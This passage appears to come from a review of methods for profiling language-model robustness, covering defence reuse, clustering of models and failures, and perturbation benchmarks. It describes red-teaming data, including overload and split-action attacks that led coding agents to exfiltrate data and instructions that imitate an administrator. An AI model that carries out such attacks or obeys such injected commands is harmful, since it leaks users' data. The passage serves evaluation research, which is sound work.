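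Helm and colleagues also used the map to reuse defences. Each defence was an example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's message. For each of 23 development models, the researchers tried 220 examples and kept the one that lowered ASR most. They then gave other models the defence chosen for their nearest neighbour on the map.

For 30 models, the development set also included a model from the same provider. On these 30, the neighbour's defence cut attack success rate (ASR) by 32.7 points and the same-provider model's defence cut it by 28.6, according to a keyword judge. With a language model as judge, the cuts were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Proximity was therefore a better guide than the provider's name, but only by 0.9 points with the second judge.

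On 15 models that received every defence, choosing among just three development models, the medoids, gave 93% of the benefit of choosing among all 23 under the keyword judge and 99% under the other judge. A developer could therefore avoid most of the optimisation by using only the medoids.

This need not mean that the population contains three kinds of model. If nearly every model responds to the same defence, a few representatives will suffice whether or not groups exist. One example was the best defence for about 40% of the targets, and the best single example, picked with hindsight, did as well as matching each model to its neighbour. The defences also made models refuse more harmless requests. Among development models using their own best defence, compliance with such requests fell from 73% to 41% under the keyword judge. On new attacks, the defences reduced harmful answers by about as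 much as they increased needless refusals.

### Types or a continuum

Helm and colleagues argue that the models have "roughly three behavioral modes". They clustered the 82 models by average linkage, and the silhouette score peaked at three groups. The peak is low and nearly flat, with scores of 0.231 for two groups, 0.250 for three, and 0.242 for both four and five. One group contains 67 models, another 12, and the last three.

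The group of three is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Inflection 3 Productivity and GLM-5, which have very low ASRs and distinctive refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly returned short content-filter messages. The group of 12 includes reasoning models such as o1 and o4-mini, along with small and medium-sized open models. Both groups look more like outliers from one broad population than distinct types. ASR also varies smoothly across the map, as we would expect if the models formed a continuum.

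K-medoids minimises total distance, so it may well place several medoids inside the group of 67. The three medoids therefore may not be the independent support for three groups that the researchers take them to be. The researchers also report no comparison with random data that lack groups. Their prediction results do not depend on whether the three groups exist, since the prediction method uses neighbours and never assigns a model to a type.

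### Families of models

The most obvious way to group models is by provider. In *Libra-Leaderboard* (December 2024), Li, Han and colleagues tested 26 models from 14 organisations on 57 safety datasets, correlated the models' scores across tasks and applied hierarchical clustering. Models from the same organisation tended to group together, as did bilingual models that shared the same languages. They took this as a sign that safety depends more on training data than on size. Because correlations ignore the overall level of the scores, this is evidence that models from the same provider have similar relative strengths and weaknesses, though tasks that are hard for every model also raise the correlations. The models tested are now at least two years old.

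Models also group by family in a newer study that involves no attacks. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 32 models the same 10,000 prompts from 13 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The models come from six families and range from GPT-2 to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They embedded the answers and averaged the distance between each pair of models' answers over all prompts. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family, compared with about five expected by chance.

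The result held with three other embedding programs, one of them 73 times smaller, which gave between 19 and 22 matches. A measure that ignores which answer belongs to which prompt, and compares only how each model's answers relate to one another, gave 14. That measure used just 256 prompts, so noise may account for some of the drop.

Family seems to matter less among recent models. Qiao and colleagues found that distances between families were smaller for models released later, and that recent models from different vendors often grouped together in the dendrogram. Under the measure with 14 matches, Gemini 3.1 Pro paired with Qwen3.7-Max. However, models that answer exam questions similarly may not share weaknesses under attack, and the map has not been used to predict such weaknesses.

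Tests of particular failures give mixed results on whether models from the same family have similar profiles. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the moral judgments of 15 models playing assigned characters. Family explained nearly all the variation in robustness, with Claude models far ahead, but none of the variation in how susceptible models were to the character. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) divided possible attacks into a grid of 625 cells and measured the overlap between two models as the number of cells where both were weak divided by the number where at least one was. The highest overlap, 0.69, was between Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Three Claude models overlapped with each other by only 0.48 to 0.55, no more than they did with the Llama and Mistral models. Two models that fail in many cells will overlap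 more by chance, so some of the 0.69 could reflect how often they fail overall.

Recent models from one company can also have differently shaped profiles, as Franco's results for three Anthropic models showed. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which covers the same three models, Fable 5.1 was the weakest in seven of ten categories but the strongest on child safety. A buyer who inferred one model's profile from another's would have missed such differences.

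### Profiles from internal activations

Some researchers profile a model by its internal activity instead of its answers. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) applies three such measures to eight open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. This method requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders lack for commercial models.

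The first measure is the entropy floor, the lowest average uncertainty about the next token that a model reaches as it reads more of a text. The other two, participation ratio and effective rank, describe how widely activity spreads over the available dimensions. If *λ*(1) to *λ*(*K*) are the variances of the activity along its *K* principal directions, the participation ratio is:

*PR* = (Σ *λ*)² / (*K* × Σ *λ*²)

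With four directions, *PR* is 1 if they all have the same variance and 0.25 if one has all the variance. Effective rank uses a formula based on entropy instead, but has the same values in these two cases.

Models with similar benchmark scores can have different internal profiles. Qwen 3B and Mistral 7B were about equally accurate on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but Qwen's activity was much more concentrated. Chakraborty and colleagues describe several "archetypes", such as confident models and compact ones, and suggest using them to select models. Each archetype has only one or two examples, and Qwen 14B appears as both a confident model and a balanced one.

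It is also unclear how much these profiles add to what benchmarks and model size already show. All nine correlations between the internal measures and benchmark scores were negative, but only one was statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Models with a lower entropy floor tended to resolve ambiguous sentences better (a correlation of −0.79), but the correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.87 when the researchers changed the lengths of text. On TruthfulQA, a correlation of −0.80 shrank to −0.29 after they controlled for model size. The researchers suggest that unusual internal measurements could warn of adversarial inputs, but these correlations come from tests without attacks.

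### Three types from six models

A researcher can also build a taxonomy by reading the results, without clustering. Mehmetcik (2026), in *The Shibboleth Effect*, had six models negotiate a fictional maritime crisis in English and in Turkish. Each model played one party in ten five-round games per language. GPT-4o rated how coercive each statement was, from 0 to 1.

| Model | English | Turkish | Change | Label |
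|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.645 | 0.765 | +0.120 | Susceptible |
| GPT-4o | 0.505 | 0.520 | +0.015 | Invariant |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.445 | 0.385 | −0.060 | Null to medium |
| Mistral Large | 0.834 | 0.770 | −0.064 | Unstable |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.870 | 0.755 | −0.115 | Reversal |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.480 | 0.185 | −0.295 | Reversal |

The taxonomy has three types. Susceptible models become more coercive in Turkish, Invariant models stay the same, and Reversal models become less coercive. Two of the types have one member each, and two of the six models fit none of them. Apart from Gemini's, the changes are spread fairly evenly from +0.12 to −0.12, so there is no obvious place to draw a boundary between types.

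The labels also depend on statistical significance in a small sample. Three of the 12 tests (two measures for each model) remained significant after correction, and the Susceptible and Reversal types come from these three. GPT-4o is labeled Invariant because its change was not significant, but with ten games per language, the study had almost no chance of detecting a small effect. Mehmetcik calls the GPT-4o result inconclusive and estimates that the DeepSeek result had about a 40% chance of reaching significance.

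Each model kept the same role throughout, so its type may partly reflect that role. Llama 4, for example, played a country modelled on Greece, which Turkish texts may well portray as an adversary. Mehmetcik compared the results with what such associations would predict and found that three of the six roles did not fit. Roles are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but they could still explain Llama's part of it.

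An earlier version of the study found a large increase in coercion for GPT-5.5, which would have made OpenAI's model Susceptible. Mehmetcik suggests that OpenAI improved its multilingual training between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is the older model. Mehmetcik calls the taxonomy provisional, acknowledges that it rests on observations of single models, and predicts that Llama 4 will also be more coercive in Arabic and Mandarin. Testing that prediction would help show whether the label describes Llama 4 beyond Turkish, but other models would have to behave the same way to show that the type exists.

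### When to name a type

Sorting models into named types is justified if there is a gap between groups that would be unlikely if models varied smoothly, and if the gap persists with other judges, requests and embedding programs. Each type also needs enough members that removing any one model would not eliminate the type. A buyer should be able to use a model's type to predict something that its average ASR does not, such as which attacks will work best against it. Researchers looking for such types should subtract each model's average ASR first, or they may only rediscover which models are robust and which are fragile.

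None of these studies has shown all of this for types of robustness. Model families come closest, but a buyer already knows who made a model, and models in the same family can have very different weak points.

A continuous map suits the present evidence better because it keeps information that labels lose. GPT-4o's change of +0.015 is closer to Qwen's −0.060 than to Llama's +0.120, and a map would show this however the models were labelled. Medoids are still useful on such a map. A developer who can test a defence on only three models can use them to choose three that are spread across the population, without assuming that each represents a type.

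## Grouping failures instead of models

Cluster analysis can group the tasks in a profile table by which models fail them, as well as grouping models by the tasks they fail. A researcher can then describe each model by its failure rate in each group of tasks, which can shorten a profile from thousands of entries to a couple of dozen.

### Failure patterns and topics

Benchmarks usually sort tasks by topic, but tasks on the same topic can expose different weaknesses. Four imaginary tasks and four imaginary models illustrate this.

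| Task | Topic | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a formula | Maths | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Solve a long word problem | Maths | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Recall a date | History | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Answer from a long passage | History | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Every model fails half of the maths tasks and half of the history tasks, so all four profiles look the same when tasks are grouped by topic. Grouping tasks by which models fail them puts the two recall tasks in one group and the two long-text tasks in another. Models A and C fail both recall tasks and neither long-text task, while B and D do the opposite. The failure pattern doesn't explain why the tasks in a group belong together, so someone still has to guess that the length of the text matters, and could be wrong.

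This grouping can also be circular. If a researcher uses a model's failures to form the groups, that model will tend to fail consistently within them. It is fairer to test a model that was not used to form the groups.

Failures of recent models do cluster. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, applies several checks to each task. All 15 models tended either to pass every check or to fail at least four, and did so more often than they would if the checks failed independently. For top models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, this pattern held on easy and intermediate tasks even after the researchers controlled for difficulty. They conclude that agents misunderstand whole tasks instead of failing individual checks. Counting failed checks would therefore overstate how many separate weaknesses an agent has.

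### How FailureScope forms its groups

*FailureScope*, published in June 2026 by Nicholas Saban of Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, groups tasks mainly by which models fail them. Saban took 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following, and recorded which of 18 models passed each one. Six of the models were commercial, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet. The other 12 were older open models, from Falcon 7B to Llama 3 70B, whose results came from an archived leaderboard.

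Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed and represented each task with two lists of numbers, one for its text and one for the 18 results. Saban replaced each missing result with that model's average pass rate. After scaling both lists to the same magnitude, Saban multiplied the text list by 0.1 and the results list by 0.9 and joined them. Squared distances between tasks therefore give the results 81 times as much weight as the text.

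A program compressed the joined lists to 30 dimensions, and the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then grouped the tasks that lay in crowded regions. HDBSCAN does not require the number of groups to be set in advance, and it labels isolated tasks as "noise" instead of forcing them into a group. GPT-5.4 then read the five tasks nearest the centre of each group and gave the group a name.

The tasks formed 25 groups with a silhouette of 0.119, and 3% of tasks were left over. Most groups mixed benchmarks; for example, some general-knowledge questions shared a group with programming tasks. When Saban resampled the tasks 50 times, the groupings were almost identical (an average adjusted Rand index of 0.99). However, the lists of numbers stayed fixed, so this does not test the choice of models or the way of filling gaps.

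### Are the 25 groups real?

A silhouette of 0.119 means the groups barely separate. To show that the groups were not due to chance, Saban shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times. In a rerun that produced 23 groups, the real data scored 0.140, the shuffled data averaged −0.085, and no shuffle reached the real score. But the shuffled data was bound to score badly because it kept the original group assignments, which the algorithm had fitted to the real data. Reclustering each shuffled table would give a fairer baseline.

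A bigger problem is that 55.2% of the entries in the table were missing. If the six commercial models had complete results, as the paper indicates, the 12 open models lacked about 83% of theirs. Most of the information about a typical task therefore comes from four OpenAI models and two Anthropic ones. Shuffling also scatters the filled-in values, so the result of the test above may partly reflect that tasks with the same gaps look alike.

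The number of groups depends heavily on how the gaps are filled. Filling them with zeros or the task's average, instead of the model's average, gives 10 groups with a silhouette of about 0.77. Those groups are not necessarily better, since tasks may be clustering together because they share gaps. But each method would give a buyer a different profile.

Many tasks in the hard set may not be hard. All four leading models failed 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam on which the best models of 2023 already scored above 80%. All four also failed 453 of the 500 short Python tasks from MBPP, although at least one of them failed only 29 of 164 similar tasks from HumanEval. Faulty scoring is a more likely explanation than lack of ability. These 809 tasks make up about two thirds of the hard set, so some of the groups may reflect problems with the test software.

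The open models had no results on the 453 Python tasks, so the method can distinguish those tasks only by their text and by the results of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. If every model fails two tasks, but for different reasons, the pass/fail table can't separate the two tasks. And because Saban dropped every task that all four leading models passed, the groups leave out weaknesses that only other models have.

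The group names are even less reliable. In an earlier version with 15 groups, GPT-5.4-nano agreed with GPT-5.4 about the kind of failure in 11 groups, but judged that only 55% of the sampled tasks fitted their group's description.

### Diagnosing a model from 50 tasks

Saban's main test leaves out one model at a time. It groups tasks using the results of the other 17 models, then uses only a few tasks to estimate how the groups rank from the left-out model's weakest to its strongest. FailureScope first picks at least three tasks from each group, then picks the rest in proportion to group size. The table shows the Kendall correlation between the estimated ranking and the true one, averaged over the 18 models.

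| How tasks are chosen | 10 tasks | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Spread over benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Item response theory | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Most uncertain outcomes | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| FailureScope's groups | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

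FailureScope clearly beats random choice at 50 tasks. Spreading tasks over the benchmarks, which needs no clustering, is a stronger baseline. It scores 0.64 at 50 tasks and slightly beats FailureScope from 100 tasks onwards. Picking the 500 tasks with the most uncertain outcomes recovers the ranking perfectly. Developers who can run only 50 tasks therefore have the best reason to use the groups.

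Even that result is hard to interpret. Taking three tasks from each of 25 groups requires 75 tasks, so a budget of 50 could not have covered them all. An appendix lists only 7 to 10 groups before the last step, which splits one large group in two, according to the main text. Nine groups would need 27 tasks, which would explain why the score jumps between budgets of 25 and 50 tasks. If so, the test ranked far fewer than 25 groups.

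Saban also predicted which groups a left-out model would fail more than half the time. The measure is AUC, the probability that a method ranks a group the model mostly fails above one it mostly passes, so guessing gives 0.5. Copying the most similar known model gave 0.88, averaging the five most similar gave 0.84, and a majority vote of all known models gave 0.74. The five-model average gave between 0.95 and 1 for the commercial models but only 0.51 for Yi-34B, an open model. The commercial models were probably easy to predict because they have close relatives in the panel and went through the same scoring. Saban does not claim that groups built from older models would work for much stronger ones.

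### Conversations and agents

The same method, without the text, grouped 363 conversation tasks by the results of five models. The tasks had up to six levels of depth, and each model attempted every task five times.

| Group | Tasks | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 21 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 97 | 0 |
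| 3 | 11 | 98 | 100 | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| 4 | 21 | 77 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 162 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The figures under the models' names are failure rates in percent. Another 96 tasks did not fit any group. The silhouette score is 0.92, but high values are almost automatic in such a table, because five pass/fail results can form only 32 patterns and tasks with the same pattern are at zero distance from each other.

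Group 5 consists mostly of the deepest conversations, which every model failed, so it doesn't show how the models differ. The groups that do are small. Saban suspects that a fault in the testing software caused GPT-5.4's failures in group 1, and treats DeepSeek's success in group 2 as a hypothesis to test on more tasks. In group 3, Sonnet's confidence interval overlaps the others' (the published intervals are 40% to 91.5% and 74.1% to 100%), but Saban says it does not and therefore treats Sonnet's lower failure rate as a real difference.

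The last dataset covers 630 attempts to make a coding agent send data to an outsider. One type of attack overloads the agent with work, another splits the harmful action into steps, and a third does both. Saban compared the verdicts of a language-model judge with a record of the network commands the agent ran.

| Attack | ASR (%) | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Judged | 100 | 73 | 96 |
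| Overload | Executed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split action | Judged | 0 | 77 | 96 |
| Split action | Executed | 30 | 92 | 98 |
| Both | Judged | 0 | 66 | 81 |
| Both | Executed | 13 | 70 | 58 |

Under the overload attack, the judge overstated the ASR by 73 to 100 points because it counted attempts in which the agents described the harmful script or wrote it as pseudocode but never ran it. It also missed real successes, reporting none against Sonnet 4.6 under the split-action attack, although Sonnet ran the commands in nine of 30 attempts. A profile based on the judge would therefore show Sonnet as weakest against the overload attack, which never worked, and would show no weakness to the split-action attack, which worked best. This conclusion comes from the execution record and does not depend on the clustering.

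### Classifying the cause of each failure

A pass/fail table records a miscalculation and a misread question the same way, as a failure. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to read each failed response. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is the list of error types it produced.

ErrorMap gives an analysing model the task, the failed response, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct responses from other models. This model lists what a correct solution requires, checks the response against each requirement, and writes a short label for the first major error. It then merges the labels into categories over several rounds and assigns each error to a category. Repeating the process within a category produces subcategories.

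Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built ErrorAtlas by using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to analyse about 7,000 failures, roughly a tenth of those by 83 models on 35 datasets. The 83 models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. This produced 17 categories of error. The most common was leaving out something the task required (15.6% of errors), followed by misinterpreting the specification (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%). On three difficult benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, about 44% of errors were slips such as miscalculating or miscounting, which have little to do with reasoning, a pattern that topic labels would have hidden.

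Models also differed in their mix of errors. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning errors made up a larger share of GPT-4o's failures than of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, while factual errors made up a larger share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. These shares are not failure rates. A model with 16 calculation errors among 40 failures has a higher share of them (40%) than a model with 20 among 100 (20%), even though it made fewer calculation errors.

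A second language model accepted 91% of the individual analyses. It chose the assigned category over a random alternative 92% of the time, but this is an easy test because most random alternatives are plainly wrong. The labels were less stable when the researchers reworded the instructions. Of 100 pairs of labels they checked by hand, 25 named different errors, and most of the rest overlapped only partly or differed in how specific they were. The broad categories were more stable. A new run with reworded instructions and a larger sample recovered 88% of them, while a smaller model with half the original sample recovered 52%.

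*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how much such labels can depend on the procedure. The paper studied how twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5, answered mathematics problems in eleven languages. Half of all failures showed evidence of more than one category, so the label depended on which category the program tested first. One category covered models that notice a necessary detail and then drop or misuse it. Changing the testing order moved its share of failures from 26% to 76%.

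Native speakers agreed almost perfectly with the labelling model about which answers were right (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but hardly agreed with it about this category (0.09). A second set of speakers agreed with the first at 0.66 on this category, so people could apply it fairly consistently. When Beesetty gave the same labelling model the instructions written for people, its agreement with the second set rose to 0.64, so much of the problem was in the original instructions.

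ErrorMap's rule of labelling the first major error settles some overlaps, but the analysing model must still identify which errors are major. The rule also discards later errors, so a weakness that usually appears late in a response will look rare. The method needs a response that shows some reasoning, so it cannot explain a bare wrong answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out many classification tasks for this reason.

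### Searching for new failures

FailureScope and ErrorMap can only find weaknesses that existing tests expose. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, use a language model to write new questions, concentrating on areas where the target model fails. The search either moves to a topic unlike those already covered or writes variations on an earlier question. It chooses which question to build on by a score:

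score = *p* + *β* × √(log *N* / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of a question's offspring that the target model failed, *n* is how often the search has built on that question, and *N* is the same count for the question it came from. The first term favours questions that have led to failures, the second favours questions the search has rarely built on, and the constant *β* sets the balance between them.

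The question-writing model can search the web and run Python to check its answers. ProbeLLM then groups the failures with HDBSCAN, using both the question and a description of the error. A language model describes each group after comparing failures at the group's edge with similar questions that the target model got right. This comparison should stop it from describing a weakness too broadly.

In 500 attempts on each of 12 models, ProbeLLM found more groups of failures than the original benchmarks did. It found 19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 10 for DeepSeek V3.2, compared with four for each model from the benchmarks. The number of grouped failures was similar for ProbeLLM and the benchmarks, so a larger sample does not explain the difference. ProbeLLM's method might, because variations on a failed question would tend to form small, tight groups. For the five models with published figures, between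 32% and 50% of the failures fitted no group.

Across OpenAI's models, the number of failure groups fell from 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to five for GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models have eliminated whole categories of error. But the error rate also fell, from 75% to 29%, which leaves far fewer failures to group. With 100 attempts on each of four benchmarks, the older model would have about 300 failures and the newer one 116. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each model would show whether the failures had become less varied.

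Some of the recorded failures are probably correct answers that were marked wrong. Human reviewers accepted 93.6% of the reference answers in a sample. If the other 6.4% were wrong and GPT-5.2 was marked wrong on all such questions, those questions would account for about a fifth of its failures. Failure rates also depend on which model wrote the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B.

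ProbeLLM can miss weaknesses that its question-writer does not write questions about, and the current version covers only questions with checkable answers, which excludes most judgments about harmful requests. It also gives each model different questions, chosen because that model was failing. The error rates therefore do not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, and they cannot be compared across models. To compare models, a developer would have to give the questions found for one model to all the others.

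## Harmless changes to wording, format and tools

A tester can also look for weaknesses by taking tasks that a model already handles and changing details that should not matter. Nobody attacks the model in such tests. If each model has its own pattern of weakness under these perturbations, a buyer can compare that pattern with the kind of input a product will receive. The main perturbations are:

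| Perturbation | Example |
|---|---|
| Typos | "whats teh population of paris" |
| Paraphrase | "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" |
| Option order | The right answer moves from A to D |
| Formatting | Options labelled (1) and (2) instead of A and B |
| Padding | Extra quotation marks or blank lines around the question |
| Tool fault | A search tool times out |
| Renamed field | flight_number becomes flightNumber |

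### Wording and layout

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) applied such changes to eight standard benchmarks. In checks by a language model and human annotators, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer them. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. "Additions" are material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.

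| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

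All eight models lose about the same amount to typos, but they differ widely on padding. GPT-5 loses almost nothing to padding, yet it is the only model that loses much to paraphrases. Differences between the models' averages account for about 24% of the variation in the table, and differences between the kinds of change account for 37%. The remaining 40% or so is a mix of noise and patterns specific to each model. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not reflect ordinary use.

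A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts even one swap between neighbouring models, which leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation barely changed the order (correlations of 0.87 to 0.91), but padding with quotation marks or blank lines changed it substantially (0.63 to 0.67).

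Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's correctness comes from wording and how much from differences in question difficulty. If a model answers a question correctly in a share *p* of its versions, the variance for that question is *p* × (1 − *p*). The brittleness score is the average of these variances divided by the variance of all the answers together. Suppose a model is always right on half the questions and right in 60% of versions on the other half. Its accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The average variance per question is 0.12, so brittleness is 75%. A model that is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest has the same accuracy but a brittleness of zero.

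Brittleness was around half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. The researchers ran each version only once, so these figures include ordinary randomness in the output and are upper limits on brittleness.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, found that reordering the answer options made models' answers least consistent. They tested four families of open models (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on factual and opinion questions, and measured consistency as how often a model gave its own most common answer across variants of a question. Consistency averaged 0.91 to 0.94 for typos and rewording, about 0.80 for new labels or formatting, and 0.41 for reordered options.

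The option-order figure is suspiciously low. It was only 0.49 even on factual questions, although a model's most common answer must appear at least as often as the right one, and the Llama models that Nalbandyan and colleagues tested still got 63% to 75% of a hard exam right after reordering. Kamal and colleagues describe mapping relabelled answers back to the original options, but for reordered options they mention only tracking the correct answer, which opinion questions do not have. If they compared answers by letter after reordering, a model that always chose the same content would look inconsistent, and one that always picked A would look perfectly consistent.

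They also found a strong statistical interaction between language model and type of change, meaning that different models are sensitive to different changes. This is more direct evidence for individual profiles than any average, though it is based partly on the doubtful option-order results.

Golsefid, whose four-model table appeared at the start, graded each type of change from level 1 to level 5. A model's Collapse Point is the level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its starting value. gpt-4o-mini collapsed at level 1 with irrelevant sentences and level 3 with padding, and phi4-mini collapsed at level 2 with noisy spelling. The two stronger models, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, did not collapse under any of these changes. Of the six types of change that leave the right answer intact, only conflicting instructions made all four models collapse, at level 2 for gpt-4o-mini, level 4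 for phi4-mini, and level 5 for o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash.

The same level can be more severe for one type than for another. For most types, the level depends on how much of the text changed, but the highest levels of conflicting instructions imitate an administrator's commands, which is closer to an attack than an accident. Performance also collapsed for all four models on the seventh type, which makes the question unanswerable. When a question rested on an impossible premise, the three commercial models detected this only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 47% for phi4-mini, the weakest model overall.

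### Disturbing an agent's instructions and tools

An agent can receive faulty information from several sources. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the tool descriptions. Information from each source can be missing, redundant or incorrect, which gives 12 families of perturbation. In a programming task, for example, the tester might remove an error message from the earlier conversation, leave an obsolete procedure beside the current one, or list a tool under the wrong name.

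Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, then 12 altered versions of each task. The benchmarks were APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, and Toolathlon, which covers tasks across software applications. The table shows the losses for six of the models, as a percentage of each model's score on the original tasks.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Loss (%) | Toolathlon, clean | Loss (%) |
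|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 5.7 | 34.0 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 4.4 | 32.0 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 23.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 28.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 27.4 | 16.0 | 55.6 |

The ten models' robustness on one benchmark is almost unrelated to their robustness on the other, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.05 between their losses. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each clean score comes from only 25 tasks. For example, GLM-5.2's clean score on Toolathlon corresponds to four successes, and one fewer would have cut its loss from 56% to 41%.

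The most damaging perturbations also differed between benchmarks. In five models with detailed results, faults in the written procedure did the most harm on APEX-Agents, but several other families of perturbations were nearly as harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other perturbation, although an agent could recover by asking the user for the missing information.

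Xu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity depends more on where information is disturbed than on how. They correlated the losses that different families caused on the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 for families with the same target, 0.37 for families with the same type of fault and 0.39 for families that shared neither. Sharing a target therefore raises the correlation slightly, but sharing a type of fault does not. The difference between 0.45 and 0.37 has a 95% interval of 0.00 to 0.15. Because the calculation removes each model's average loss under each family, it shows which tasks tend to have losses together but cannot show whether models have different profiles.

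Small errors in an agent's tools can do more harm than obvious ones. When the researchers made a tool's description false, the success rate of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, fell by 21 points. Removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about five points. A missing tool produces an error that the agent can react to, but a false description does not. In 27 of 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong.

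### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton treat robustness as one part of reliability. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with 12 metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
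| Consistency | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost and time stay steady |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and field names change |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy kept when the request is paraphrased |
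| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close each stated confidence is to the outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

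Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, and 0.04 if three succeed.

Each robustness metric is a ratio with a ceiling, or clamp, of 1:

robustness = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1)

Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks normally, 57% with tool faults, 63% with new data formats and 54% with paraphrased requests. Its fault robustness is 57/60 = 0.95 and its prompt robustness is 54/60 = 0.90. The environment ratio is 63/60 = 1.05, which the clamp reduces to 1. The average of the three is 0.95.

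The clamp keeps a lucky gain from cancelling a real loss elsewhere, but it also means that random variation can only lower a score. An agent unaffected by new formats will therefore average slightly below 1. The ratio also compares totals, so an agent that fails five tasks it used to pass and passes five it used to fail looks perfectly robust.

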